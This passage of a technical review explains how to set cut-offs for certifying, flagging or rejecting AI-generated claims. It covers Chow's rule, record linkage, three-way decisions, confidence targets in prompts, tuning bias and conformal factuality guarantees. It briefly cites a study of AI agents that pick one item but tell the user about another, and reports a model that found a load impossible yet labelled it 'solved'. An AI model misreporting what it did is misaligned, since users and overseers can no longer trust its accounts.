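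With two classes, true and false, and a penalty of 1 for either error, Chow's rule is a special case of the cut-offs above. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, the system certifies claims with risk scores up to 0.2, rejects those at 0.8 or above, and abstains on the rest. Chow's two cut-offs always add up to 1 because both errors carry the same penalty.

Chow proved that no other rule gives fewer errors for the same share of withheld inputs. He also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the withheld share alone. Suppose a system raises its limit on the probability of error from 0.10 to 0.20, and the share of inputs it withholds falls from 30 to 20 per cent. The newly classified inputs, a tenth of the total, each have an error probability between 0.10 and 0.20, so the overall error rate rises by 1 to 2 percentage points.

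These results assume that the system knows the exact probability of each class. With estimated probabilities, the rule no longer guarantees the best trade-off, and separate limits for each class can do better. His relation between errors and withheld inputs can be used to test the estimates. If labelled examples show that errors rose by 5 points in the case above, the estimated probabilities were wrong.

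### Fellegi and Sunter's two cut-offs

*Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969), published a year before Chow's paper, analyses a problem closer to accepting, flagging or rejecting a claim. A statistical office has two files of records and wants to know which pairs describe the same person. It can declare each pair a link, a non-link or a possible link, and a clerk then has to examine the possible links by hand.

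Fellegi and Sunter set maximum acceptable rates for false links among unmatched pairs of records and false non-links among matched pairs, then asked which rule leaves the fewest pairs for clerks to review. Their rule ranks pairs by the ratio m/u, where m is the probability of seeing a particular pattern of agreements and disagreements if the records match, and u is its probability if they don't. The office links the pairs with the highest ratios, declares those with the lowest ratios non-links, and sends the rest to the clerks. Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same two error rates leaves fewer pairs to review.

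They also proved, as a corollary, that any two positive cut-offs on the ratio, with the upper one above the lower, are the best possible at some pair of error rates. If a score ranks claims in the order of this ratio, almost any two cut-offs on the score, including 0.45 and 0.65, are therefore optimal at some pair of error rates. To justify a particular pair of cut-offs, a developer has to defend the error rates that come with it. If high enough error rates are acceptable, the middle group can be empty, with no claims sent to the clerks.

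In practice, there are too many possible patterns to estimate m and u for each one. Fellegi and Sunter therefore assumed that agreement on one item is independent of agreement on another, both among matched pairs and among unmatched pairs. This makes it possible to multiply the ratios for the separate items, or add their logarithms. Agreement on a rare surname is stronger evidence of a match than agreement on a common one, disagreement is evidence against a match, and a missing surname is not evidence either way.

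The assumption of independence can fail when records belong to siblings who live together. Suppose that matched pairs of records agree on surname 90 per cent of the time and on address 80 per cent of the time, while unmatched pairs do so 1 and 2 per cent of the time. The ratios are 90 for surname and 40 for address, which multiply to 3,600. But if four in five of the unmatched pairs with the same surname also share an address, the true ratio for agreement on both is only 90, the same as for surname alone. The same problem arises with extracted claims when several documents repeat one source.

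The ratio m/u also shows how cost-based cut-offs depend on the input. For claims, m is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and u is the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. The table converts the cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.75 into cut-offs on m/u.

| Share of input claims that are false | Certify if m/u is at least | Reject if m/u is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 0.04 |
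| 40% | 12.7 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 76 | 1.33 |

If 10 per cent of incoming claims are false, evidence that is three times as common for true claims as for false ones is enough to certify a claim. If 80 per cent are false, the evidence has to be 76 times as common. Fellegi and Sunter's cut-offs don't change with the share of false claims, because they are set by fixing the error rates among true claims and among false claims separately. The cost of errors does depend on how many false claims come in. *Cost Optimal Record/Entity Matching* (Verykios, Elmagarmid and Moustakides, 2001) contrasts a rule for matching records that minimises cost with older rules that minimise clerical review.

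### Yao's three-way decisions

Yao reached the same structure from rough set theory, a branch of mathematics about sets whose membership can't be fully determined from the available information. His *Three-way decisions with probabilistic rough sets* (2010) sets two thresholds, α and β, on the probability that an object belongs to a set. In Yao's *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)*, they represent the tolerated levels of incorrect acceptance and incorrect rejection. Liu, Yao and Li (2011) explain that the system computes the thresholds from the costs, then accepts objects in one region, rejects those in another and defers a decision on those in the boundary region. The acceptance threshold is the higher one because α and β apply to the probability that a claim is true.

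Yao's general version has six costs, one for each of the three verdicts on a true object and on a false one. It can therefore represent something that the single cost c leaves out, namely that flagging may cost more for a true claim than for a false one. A false claim takes up a checker's time, whereas a true one takes up the same time and also delays the answer. If flagging costs c₁ for a true claim and c₂ for a false one, the cut-offs on the probability that a claim is false become

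certify if p ≤ c₁/(c₁ + A − c₂),

reject if p ≥ (B − c₁)/(B − c₁ + c₂).

With A = 10 and B = 2 as before, c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.095 and 0.67. The band is narrower than the earlier one from 0.05 to 0.75 because flagging a true claim now incurs a greater loss. The derivation assumes that a wrong verdict incurs a greater loss than flagging, that flagging incurs at least as great a loss as a correct verdict, and that all the losses and probabilities are known. Yao's contribution is a way to calculate both thresholds from those inputs, though someone still has to choose the losses.

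### Stating the target in the prompt

A developer can also give the cut-off to the model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests of language models encourage guessing, because they score a wrong answer and "I don't know" both as zero. They propose stating a cut-off, t, and a scoring rule in each question. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, and that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points.

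If an answer has a probability q of being correct, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

This is above zero only if q is greater than t, so the penalty matches the stated target. A target of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9. For 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. The rule is equivalent to the single cut-off B/(A + B). Withholding a correct answer loses B = 1 point and a wrong answer loses A = t/(1 − t) points, so the cut-off on the risk of error is 1 − t. A target of 0.9 therefore corresponds to a risk cut-off of 0.10, and a risk cut-off of 0.45 to a target of only 0.55.

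Models respond to such a rule, but they don't follow it accurately. In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions, with stated targets of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The models declined more often as the target rose, but at the two highest targets all four scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question. At the 0.75 target, where the penalty for a wrong answer was 3, a negative score means that more than a quarter of the answers given were wrong, although the prompt had asked for more than 75 per cent confidence. At the 0.9 target, where the penalty was 9, more than a tenth were wrong.

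Kalai and colleagues added a check in which each model produced two answers, compared them and declined if they disagreed. With the scoring rule in the prompt, this raised every model's score at every penalty above zero. (At a penalty of zero, declining never improves the score, so they had the model choose the better of its two answers instead.) The models needed a better signal of uncertainty to make good use of the stated target.

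In October 2026, Yang and Wang tested a target of 0.9 on engineering problems, some of them impossible (*Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, 2026). The problems involved either a steel beam, sometimes under a load that would make it collapse, or a turbine disk, sometimes at a speed that would make it burst. The model had to label its reply "solved" or "cannot solve". Prompts with the target also included a scoring rule of 1 point for a correct answer, −9 for a wrong one and 0 for "cannot solve".

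The target worked well on the disks for two of Anthropic's models. Opus 4.8 rejected 5 of the 18 impossible disks under the ordinary prompt and all 18 with the target. Opus 5 went from 9 to 18. Neither model raised a false alarm on the 18 valid disks. After correction for 40 comparisons, the gain was statistically significant for Opus 4.8 but not for Opus 5.

The gains on beams varied from model to model. Haiku 5.5, also from Anthropic, raised no false alarms without the target but declined 16 of 20 valid beams with it. That is a heavy loss for a user who needs the results, but declining may still have been the right choice under the scoring rule. Haiku had solved only 14 of the 20 valid beams under the ordinary prompt. If it couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, its chance of being correct was about 70 per cent, well below the target of 90. (Some of the other six replies may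 have been missing instead of wrong, which would raise that figure.) A false alarm can thus come from a well-calibrated model as well as from one that declines too readily.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the penalty because, as Yang and Wang point out, the prompt both set a penalty and drew attention to the option of declining. In a separate comparison without any points, they reworded the instruction so that the model should decline if any requested quantity had no valid value. Opus 5 then rejected 17 of 18 impossible disks, compared with 13 under the ordinary wording. It had rejected only 9 of the same disks with the same ordinary prompt nine days earlier, so part of the gain with the target may be variation between runs.

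Other replies suggest that the label doesn't always follow from the model's findings. Opus 5 sometimes wrote that a load was beyond the collapse limit and still reported "solved". On a set of new problems, it accepted 21 of 40 impossible designs when asked for a full answer, but rejected all 40 when asked only whether the load or speed was possible. A confidence target in the prompt can't work as a cut-off if the model doesn't base the label on its own findings.

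A developer can test a new cut-off on stored risk scores, but must run the model again to test a new target in the prompt.

### When the costs are unknown or disputed

All of this assumes that someone can say how bad each outcome would be, which the people who proposed confidence targets doubt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes penalties based on real harms as ideal but impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. In the later version, Kalai and colleagues note that an invented meaning for an acronym does less damage than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. They also say that OpenAI's published guidance only ranks the outcomes, with a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking is compatible with every cut-off between 0 and 1, because it doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than the next.

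They propose stating a target openly, even if it is somewhat arbitrary, and testing models at several targets. This works for comparing models, because each model is given the rule and nobody has to agree on the right penalty. It doesn't help a developer about to release a system, because the system has to apply a particular cut-off to every claim.

The usual reply to the objection is that a developer who refuses to state the costs still chooses a cut-off that implies a ratio between them. For example, a developer who certifies claims with up to a 45 per cent chance of being false, and pays someone to check the rest, is acting as if a false certification cost about twice as much as a check. The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if the score is calibrated and the model's assumptions about costs hold. If the score is uncalibrated, nobody knows what ratio the cut-off implies. Even when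 the ratio is known, it describes only the effect of the cut-off. The developer may not believe that ratio, and the cut-off gives no reason to think it is right.

Rough estimates of harm can still rule out many cut-offs. Suppose two hospitals both put the harm of flagging a claim at 0.5, but one puts the harm of certifying a false claim at 5 and the other at 20. Their certification cut-offs are then 0.10 and 0.025. They disagree only about claims with a risk between those two values, and both would rule out a cut-off of 0.45, which would be right only if the harm of a false certification were about 1.1. Neither hospital needs to estimate B, the harm of a false rejection, to set its certification cut-off, because B doesn't affect that cut-off as long as there is an uncertain band.

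Moderate mistakes in estimating losses also do little harm. If the true loss from a false certification is 10 but the developer assumes 5, the cut-off is 0.10 instead of 0.05. This affects only claims with a risk between the two, and certifying one of them adds at most 0.5 to the expected loss compared with flagging it. With a cut-off of 0.45, certifying the riskiest claims below it adds about 4 each.

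The objection is stronger when the people who set the cut-off don't bear its consequences. A false certification mostly harms the user, flagging takes up a reviewer's time, and withholding too much loses customers for the company that sells the system. The three groups can agree on every probability and still want different cut-offs. We can use the formula to calculate how far apart those cut-offs are, but not to decide whose losses should count.

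Very large harms lead to cut-offs that are hard to apply. If certifying a false claim carries a loss of 1,000 and flagging a claim carries a loss of 0.5, the certification cut-off is a risk of 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. Doubling or halving the harm then hardly matters, because few scorers can tell a risk of 1 in 2,000 from a risk of 1 in 200, and checking such a low rate takes thousands of labelled claims. Without those labels, the losses favour flagging nearly every claim.

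## How do developers pick cut-offs in practice?

To set a cut-off by weighing the harm of different errors, a developer needs a loss value for each kind of error and a score that works as a probability. Many developers have neither, so some use a conventional value such as 0.5, or justify a value from the score's formula, as Yu and colleagues did for 0.45 and 0.65. Others search for the value that performs best on labelled examples. A developer can also start from an error rate that users would tolerate, or from the number of claims that reviewers have time to check.

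### Cut-offs set without labelled data

*MiniCheck* (2024), a study of models that check claims against documents, puts the cut-off halfway between the lowest and highest possible scores, which is 0.5 for most such models. Much of the earlier work tuned a separate cut-off for each dataset, which a developer can't do without labels for their own documents. Results at the midpoint therefore better reflect how a checker would perform in use. According to the study, most checkers give scores near the ends of the range, so small changes to the cut-off have little effect.

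A single cut-off doesn't always suit different datasets. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) compares using one cut-off per dataset with using one per scorer. The best cut-offs for two of its datasets were so far apart that a shared one risked poor results on at least one dataset.

A shared cut-off can also fail when the same score means different things for different detectors. *Phantom Merge* (2026) examines AI agents that pick one item but tell the user about another, and applies a cut-off of 0.05 to all its detectors. One detector, based on word frequencies, flagged all 274 test claims, of which 156 were faulty and 118 were correct.

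In *SAFEPASSAGE*, Barrow, Patel and colleagues (2025) set an alignment-score cut-off of 0.6 for a system that extracts facts such as hearing dates from legal documents. The system rejects any fact that scores lower. For each fact, a language model also copies out the supporting passage, and a program looks for that passage in the document. The alignment score is the number of matching characters divided by the length of the best match, so a higher score means a closer match. In one example, 31 of 35 characters match, giving a score of 0.886.

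The program has to allow some differences because models correct spelling and scanning errors as they copy. Even the best models in the test copied 5 to 10 per cent of passages inexactly. Barrow and colleagues describe 0.6 as a compromise between keeping altered passages and excluding invented ones, but they report no results for other values. At 0.6, 14 of 35 characters can differ, so a passage with one wrong digit in a date would easily pass, and the next stage would have to catch the error.

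In that stage, an entailment model scores whether the matching text in the document supports the fact. The best version caught 85.7 per cent of the unsupported facts, and 92.8 per cent of the facts it flagged were unsupported. Both figures depend on a second cut-off, whose value Barrow and colleagues don't give. Their annotators made about 250 judgements an hour, so they could have tested the first cut-off in two hours by labelling 500 passages with alignment scores around 0.6 and counting the invented ones.

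### Starting from an error rate or a review budget

Suppose users will accept that up to 20 per cent of certified claims are false. Among the ten invented claims from the first section, certifying those with risk scores up to 0.31 means that one in four is false (25 per cent), which is over the limit. Certifying those up to 0.48 means that one in six is false (17 per cent), which is within it. A search that raises the cut-off until it first breaks the limit stops at 0.20, while a search for the highest cut-off that meets the limit ends at 0.48. With thousands of labelled claims and a good score, the two searches would usually end closer together. Neither search ensures that the limit will hold on new claims. That requires a method with a statistical guarantee.

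A developer with a review budget fixes the amount of checking instead. Barrow and colleagues suggest using their scores to rank extracted facts or flag them for review, but they don't set a budget. At their annotators' speed, one reviewer could check 2,000 claims in eight hours. If a system extracts 10,000 claims a day, it can send the riskiest 20 per cent to the reviewer and certify the rest. The cut-off is the score that separates the two groups.

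That cut-off changes with the input. If an attack doubled the number of risky claims from 2,000 to 4,000, the reviewer would still check only 2,000, and the system would certify the other 2,000. A budget keeps the workload constant but lets the error rate rise. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, similarly note that clinicians may prefer a higher or lower cut-off depending on their priorities for health and resources.

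### What a search maximises

A developer with labelled claims can try many cut-offs and keep the best, but has to decide what "best" means. One common target is F1, which combines precision (the share of certified claims that are true) with recall (the share of true claims that the system certifies):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Another target is Youden's index, the share of true claims the system certifies minus the share of false claims it certifies. Under a stricter target, developers discard every cut-off that certifies a false claim, then pick the one that certifies the most true claims. On the ten invented claims, the three targets lead to three different cut-offs. The last column applies the losses from the previous section, 10 for certifying a false claim and 2 for losing a true one, and assumes no claims are flagged.

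| Search target | Cut-off | True claims certified | False claims certified | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 (0.86) | 0.63 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 20 |
| Highest Youden's index (0.58) | 0.48 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 12 |
| Most true claims with no false ones | 0.20 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 6 |

With these losses, the F1 cut-off is worse than not using the system, since certifying nothing would lose 12. F1 also depends on which claims the developer is trying to find. If the aim is to catch false claims, as in Barrow and colleagues' tests, precision and recall refer to the withheld claims, and F1 peaks at a cut-off of 0.48 instead of 0.63.

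Choosing a cut-off by Youden's index implicitly sets how bad a false certification is relative to losing a true claim. If p is the share of incoming claims that are false, maximising the index minimises the expected loss only if a false certification is (1 − p)/p times as bad as losing a true claim. That is 9 times as bad when 10 per cent of the input is false, and a quarter as bad when 80 per cent is false. The same holds for balanced accuracy, the measure in *MiniCheck*, which is the average of the share of true claims certified and the share of false claims withheld, and so always has its maximum at the same cut-off as Youden's index.

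The index doesn't contain p, so the cut-off it gives doesn't depend on the share of false claims. *Optimum binary cut-off threshold of a diagnostic test* reports simulations of medical tests in which Youden cut-offs stayed almost the same as the share of ill patients varied. Cut-offs that maximised mutual information, a measure of how much the test result reveals about the diagnosis, fell steadily as that share rose.

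Changing a cut-off can barely affect F1 but greatly change the mix of errors. *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (2026) compares a fixed cut-off of 0.5 with a tuned one for four models that decide which videos to keep. Tuning changed F1 by no more than 0.06, but recall fell by 10 to 33 percentage points. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the filter kept 60 per cent of the suitable videos after tuning, down from 94 per cent, but 29 per cent of the videos it kept were suitable, up from 20 per cent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a missed video matters.

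*Phantom Merge* reports two cut-offs for the same score, each chosen by maximising F1 on a different set of development examples. Their F1 on the test claims was almost equal (0.895 and 0.891), but one missed 20 faulty claims and raised 12 false alarms, while the other missed 9 and raised 27.

F1 can also barely change with the cut-off. *EverydayGPT* (2026), which describes a question-answering system with a confidence cut-off, chooses 0.5, where F1 peaks, but F1 ranged only from 0.213 to 0.226 across cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.9. The refusal rate is a better reason to choose 0.5, since it was close to zero there and rose sharply above 0.7.

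The right target also depends on what the verdicts are for. *Verify with Caution* (2025) uses automatic checkers to estimate how many errors each of six systems makes. It tunes the cut-off on one system's labelled claims and tests it on the other five. Choosing the cut-off that made the estimated error rate match the true one improved the estimates for the other systems, while choosing it for balanced accuracy made them worse. An estimate of the total number of errors can be accurate even when many verdicts are wrong, if false certifications and wrongly withheld claims cancel out.

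### A search for cut-offs on medical claims

Shao (2026), in *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used the strict kind of search. The system answers medical questions from sources such as drug labels and research abstracts. It gives each claim three scores from 0 to 1, for how strongly the evidence supports it, conflicts with it, or limits it to certain conditions. Each score is the highest value from any one passage, so a single strong passage is enough for a high score.

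The system then certifies the claim, accepts it with conditions, marks it as conflicting or omits it. It uses these verdicts to choose one of four actions for the whole question: a full answer, a partial answer, a warning about conflicting evidence, or no answer. Action accuracy is the share of questions on which it chooses the expected action.

Shao tried combinations of cut-offs on 314 development questions and discarded any that let through an unsupported critical claim. From the rest, he chose the combination that retained the most usable claims, breaking ties by higher action accuracy and then higher F1. The chosen cut-offs were 0.35 for support, 0.55 for conflict and 0.30 for acceptance with conditions. With these, the system retained 99.3 per cent of usable claims on the development questions and 97.3 per cent on 319 test questions. By Shao's main measure, it let through no unsupported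 critical claims on either set.

The same cut-offs were poor at choosing actions. Shao compared them with a version whose rules vary by question type. For example, questions about pregnancy often need a conditional answer even when the evidence offers some support. The table gives the action accuracy of both versions and of several simpler methods.

| Method | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Always give a full answer | 50% | 59% |
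| Three global cut-offs | 52% | 55% |
| Rules that vary by question type | 92% | 90% |
| The same rules with shuffled evidence | 83% | 81% |
| Most common action for the question type, no evidence | 90% | 89% |
| Most common action for the source and question type, no evidence | 93% | 93% |

On the test questions, the three tuned cut-offs did worse than always giving a full answer. The rules that vary by question type did far better, but most of that gain is possible without using any evidence. Guessing the most common action for each question type was right on only six fewer development questions and two fewer test questions than those rules. Shao points out that such guesses select no claims and cite no evidence, so they can't replace the system. Still, their accuracy means that the rise from 52 to 92 per cent is only weak support for the idea that setting cut-offs by question type improves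 how claims are judged. Shuffling the evidence reduced accuracy by about nine points, so the evidence had some effect.

The labels may explain why guessing works so well. Shao generated them automatically, partly from the type of source and claim, so a method that uses similar information can recover many of them. Human reviewers checked 100 items and agreed with the automatic labels on 73. Of the 27 disagreements, 22 were about whether the evidence supported a claim fully or only under certain conditions. In the other five, the reviewers found support for claims whose evidence had been labelled as conflicting.

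The result of zero unsupported critical claims is also uncertain. In an appendix, Shao calculates the share of selected critical claims that aren't labelled supportable. With the global cut-offs, this share was 4.2 per cent on the development questions and 4.9 per cent on the test questions. With the rules by question type, it was 1.0 and 2.6 per cent. Shao treats this as a supplementary measure because it doesn't account for how the system discloses conflicts, but he defines the main measure in almost the same way and doesn't explain the difference. A search that required zero on the supplementary measure would have rejected the chosen cut-offs.

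Another appendix reports what happens when each cut-off moves by 0.05. Raising the conditional-acceptance cut-off from 0.30 to 0.35 reduced the share of usable claims retained from 99.3 to 81.6 per cent on the development questions and from 97.3 to 80.9 per cent on the test questions. Action accuracy fell from 52 to 41 per cent on the development questions and from 55 to 47 per cent on the test questions. The main measure of unsupported claims stayed at zero. The chosen value of 0.30 is therefore close to a level at which many more usable claims are lost.

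In the version with rules by question type, moving any one global cut-off by 0.05 changed no result. This version uses the global cut-offs only as a fallback, so that result isn't evidence of robustness. This version's selection code contains 141 numeric constants, and Shao doesn't explain how he chose them. In a more informative test, he shifted a score used by one group of rules at a time by up to 0.10, and action accuracy fell by at most about four percentage points.

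### Why a tuned cut-off looks too good

If a developer tries many cut-offs on a set of labelled claims and reports the best result from that same set, the result will on average overstate how well the cut-off works. Each measured error rate depends partly on chance, and the cut-off with the best result is likely to have benefited from it. Testing the chosen cut-off on other labelled claims removes this bias.

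The effect is easy to calculate when the search allows no errors. In the ten-claim example, the lowest score of a false claim is 0.31, so a developer could set the cut-off just below that and measure no false certifications. But if a new false claim from the same source is ranked by score with the four known ones, it is equally likely to take any of the five places. It therefore has a one in five chance of scoring below 0.31, where the system would certify it, so the expected rate of false certification is 20 per cent. With 99 labelled false claims, the expected rate would be 1 per cent.

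Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, measured the bias for Youden's index by simulating diagnostic tests with a true sensitivity (the share of ill people the test detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) of 84 per cent. Simulated studies that chose the cut-off and measured accuracy on the same 40 people typically reported about 90 per cent for both. With 200 people, they reported 86 per cent. Smoothing the ROC curve or assuming a particular distribution of scores reduced the bias, but these methods did less well when their assumptions were wrong.

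Levis and colleagues found a similar bias in data from 44,503 people who had answered a depression questionnaire. In the full data, a cut-off of 8 gave the highest Youden's index. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes and chose a new cut-off in each sample. With 100 people per sample, the chosen cut-offs ranged from 2 to 21, and sensitivity appeared 6.4 percentage points too high on average. This bias fell to 4.9 points with 200 people, 2.2 with 500 and 1.8 with 1,000. Even with 1,000 people, the cut-offs ranged from 5 to 11. When they used 8 in every sample, the average error was less than one point at every size.

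Specificity was hardly affected, mainly because far more participants were healthy. Only 10 per cent had depression, so a sample of 100 contained about ten cases from which to estimate sensitivity. The same problem arises with claims when errors are rare. If 2 per cent of 1,000 labelled claims are false, developers have only 20 false claims with which to set a certification cut-off.

The choice of examples can change a cut-off even in a large dataset. *Detecting Statements in Text* (2024) describes a method that sets a separate cut-off for each claim by asking people to label selected texts. The researchers tested it by splitting a collection of climate change texts into three parts of 7,812 texts and tuning the cut-offs on each part. For the same claim, the cut-offs differed by up to 0.12 when tuning ran to completion on all three parts, and by more when it stopped early.

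Shao avoided the bias for his three global cut-offs by testing them on separate questions, where the share of usable claims retained was two points lower. Separate data helps only if no other part of the system was fitted to it. *Phantom Merge* used the same examples to set one detector's weights and its cut-off, so those examples can't independently test the cut-off.

### Chain-of-Self-Questioning and the choice of 0.90

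In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) reports results at five cut-offs but does not clearly explain how he chose among them. In his method, Chain-of-Self-Questioning, a model lists the information it needs to answer a question. For each item, it states a factual claim and its confidence in that claim. If the average confidence reaches the cut-off, the model receives the accepted claims and can answer. Otherwise, the system declines to answer.

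Şenol tested the method with eleven models on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. The table gives the average results per 100 questions for the main version. For the baseline, Şenol prompted the model to think before answering and didn't allow it to decline.

| Cut-off on average confidence | Answered | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 86.9 | 13.1 |
| 0.50 | 94.5 | 83.6 | 10.9 |
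| 0.60 | 94.4 | 83.6 | 10.8 |
| 0.70 | 94.3 | 83.5 | 10.8 |
| 0.80 | 93.7 | 83.2 | 10.5 |
| 0.90 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 8.9 |

Şenol gives two accounts of how he chose 0.90 as the primary cut-off. In the method description, he says he evaluated all five values before selecting it. Elsewhere he calls it prespecified, and he names it in both of his hypotheses. The only sweep he reports uses all 817 questions, with none held back for testing. If he chose 0.90 from that sweep, he chose it on the test data. He also mentions an earlier pilot with open-ended answers. He could have taken the value from that pilot, but he doesn't say that he did.

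The uncertainty matters little for his main conclusion, because every cut-off gave fewer wrong answers than the baseline for all eleven models. It matters more for the size of the reduction, which was 17 per cent at a cut-off of 0.50, 20 per cent at 0.80 and 32 per cent, the headline figure, at 0.90. Any method that lets the model decline can also be expected to reduce wrong answers somewhat, since the baseline had to answer every question.

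Raising the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.90 avoided 1.6 wrong answers per 100 questions but withheld 4.5 correct ones. The higher cut-off is better only if giving a wrong answer is at least 2.8 times as bad as withholding a correct one. Şenol recommends 0.90 where an unsupported answer is worse than referring the question to someone else, but he doesn't say how much worse.

Şenol's five values also include none between 0.80 and 0.90, where most of the change occurs, and none above 0.90. A cut-off of 0.85 or 0.95 might suit some users better. Almost nothing changes between 0.50 and 0.80, because few questions have an average confidence in that range. Another version of the method has further cut-offs of 0.65 and 0.40 for the claims that matter most to the answer, and Şenol did not vary these.

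Şenol also tested five of the models on 300 questions from Natural Questions at the 0.90 cut-off. Wrong answers fell from 41 to 27 per 100 questions, and the models answered 83 of every 100. This is better evidence that 0.90 works on questions outside the sweep. But the test included no other cut-offs, so it can't show whether 0.90 is a better choice than 0.80 for those questions.

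## Can a cut-off guarantee a low rate of false claims?

A cut-off tuned on labelled examples usually does worse on new claims, and the searches in the previous section put no limit on how much worse. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods from the late 1990s, can provide one. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applied it to language models' answers and called the result conformal factuality. The developer chooses a target, such as 80 per cent. The method then finds a cut-off at which, on average, at least 80 per cent of answers contain no false claims after filtering, even if the score isn't calibrated.

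### Finding the cut-off

A language model splits each answer into claims, and a scorer gives every claim a confidence score. The system keeps the claims that score above the cut-off and deletes the rest. To set the cut-off, people label every claim in a calibration set of answers as true or false.

For each calibration answer, the developer finds the lowest cut-off above which every claim is true. This is the highest score among its false claims. Suppose an answer has true claims at 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50, and false ones at 0.61 and 0.30. Its cut-off is 0.61, which removes both false claims but also the true claim at 0.50.

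Let n be the number of calibration answers and α the tolerated share of answers with a false claim. The developer sorts the n safe cut-offs from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose nine calibration answers have lowest safe cut-offs of 0.20, 0.31, 0.35, 0.42, 0.48, 0.55, 0.61, 0.74 and 0.90. The table gives the cut-off for four targets.

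| Target (1 − α) | (n + 1)(1 − α) | Position k | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 | 7th | 0.61 |
| 80% | 8 | 8th | 0.74 |
| 90% | 9 | 9th | 0.90 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 10th | none |

With only nine values, the system must delete every claim to meet the 95 per cent target. To meet it without deleting everything, the system needs at least 19 calibration answers, and a 99 per cent target needs at least 99.

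### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes that the calibration answers and the new answer are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. This is true of independent draws from one unchanging source, but it may not be true if the calibration answers are to last year's questions and the new answer is to one of this year's.

In the example, the new answer also has a lowest safe cut-off, although nobody knows it. If the ten answers are exchangeable and no two values are equal, the new value is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It therefore has a 7 in 10 chance of being no higher than 0.61, the seventh of the nine known values. Whenever that happens, a cut-off of 0.61 removes every false claim from the new answer. (Mohri and Hashimoto add tiny random numbers to the scores to break ties.)

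The guarantee holds even when the scores are poor. For example, it holds for one of Mohri and Hashimoto's baselines, which assigns scores at random. But if false claims often score high, safe cut-offs must be high too, and the filter deletes many true claims along with the false ones. A better scorer lets the filter keep more of the answer at the same target.

Under the same assumptions, the chance that a filtered answer is free of false claims exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration answers, so the method isn't needlessly strict. The limit is 10 percentage points with nine calibration answers and about one with 100.

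### The first results, with GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24, so their figures are weak evidence of current models' error rates. They took 50 inputs from each of three datasets and labelled the claims themselves, because they had found many errors in earlier labels by crowd workers. Their best practical score measured how well a claim agreed with five more sampled answers.

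Deleting claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from 30 to 80 per cent on biographies, from 78 to 93 per cent on Natural Questions and from 75 to 95 per cent on maths problems. The biographies lost about half of their claims. A gain of about 15 points required deleting about a quarter of the claims on Natural Questions and about a tenth on maths problems.

In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed his date and place of birth and a statement about award nominations, but kept the description of his newspaper career. In another biography, of a Colombian high jumper, the filter removed every claim, and the system then replied that it was uncertain and recommended a search engine. Under the guarantee, this reply counts as a success because it contains no false claim.

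### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee applies to whole answers. With a target of 80 per cent, up to one answer in five may contain a false claim, and the reader can't tell which. The share of false claims is usually much lower than the share of faulty answers. If every answer has ten claims left after filtering and one answer in five contains a single false claim, 2 per cent of the remaining claims are false. The method doesn't directly control the overall share of false claims, though the average share per answer can't exceed α.

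The guaranteed rate is also an average over all kinds of answers. A system that gets 95 per cent of its answers right on common topics and 70 per cent on rare ones meets a 90 per cent target if four in five questions are about common topics. But only 70 per cent of the answers will be right for someone who asks only about rare topics.

The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets a developer might draw, but a real system uses a cut-off from only one set. With 100 calibration answers and a target of 90 per cent, the achieved rate has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across sets. About 45 per cent of sets give a cut-off that falls short of the target, and about one in 18 gives a rate below 85 per cent. With 1,000 calibration answers, the standard deviation is about one percentage point.

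Mohri and Hashimoto found a larger spread. They split each set of 50 answers in half, chose the cut-off on one half and tested it on the other, and repeated this 1,000 times. The results had a standard deviation of about 9 points, partly because each test used only 25 answers.

### Different cut-offs for different questions

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, measured how much the error rate can vary around its average. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages and grouped the people by how often readers had viewed those pages. With a single cut-off, biographies of little-known people were substantially less reliable.

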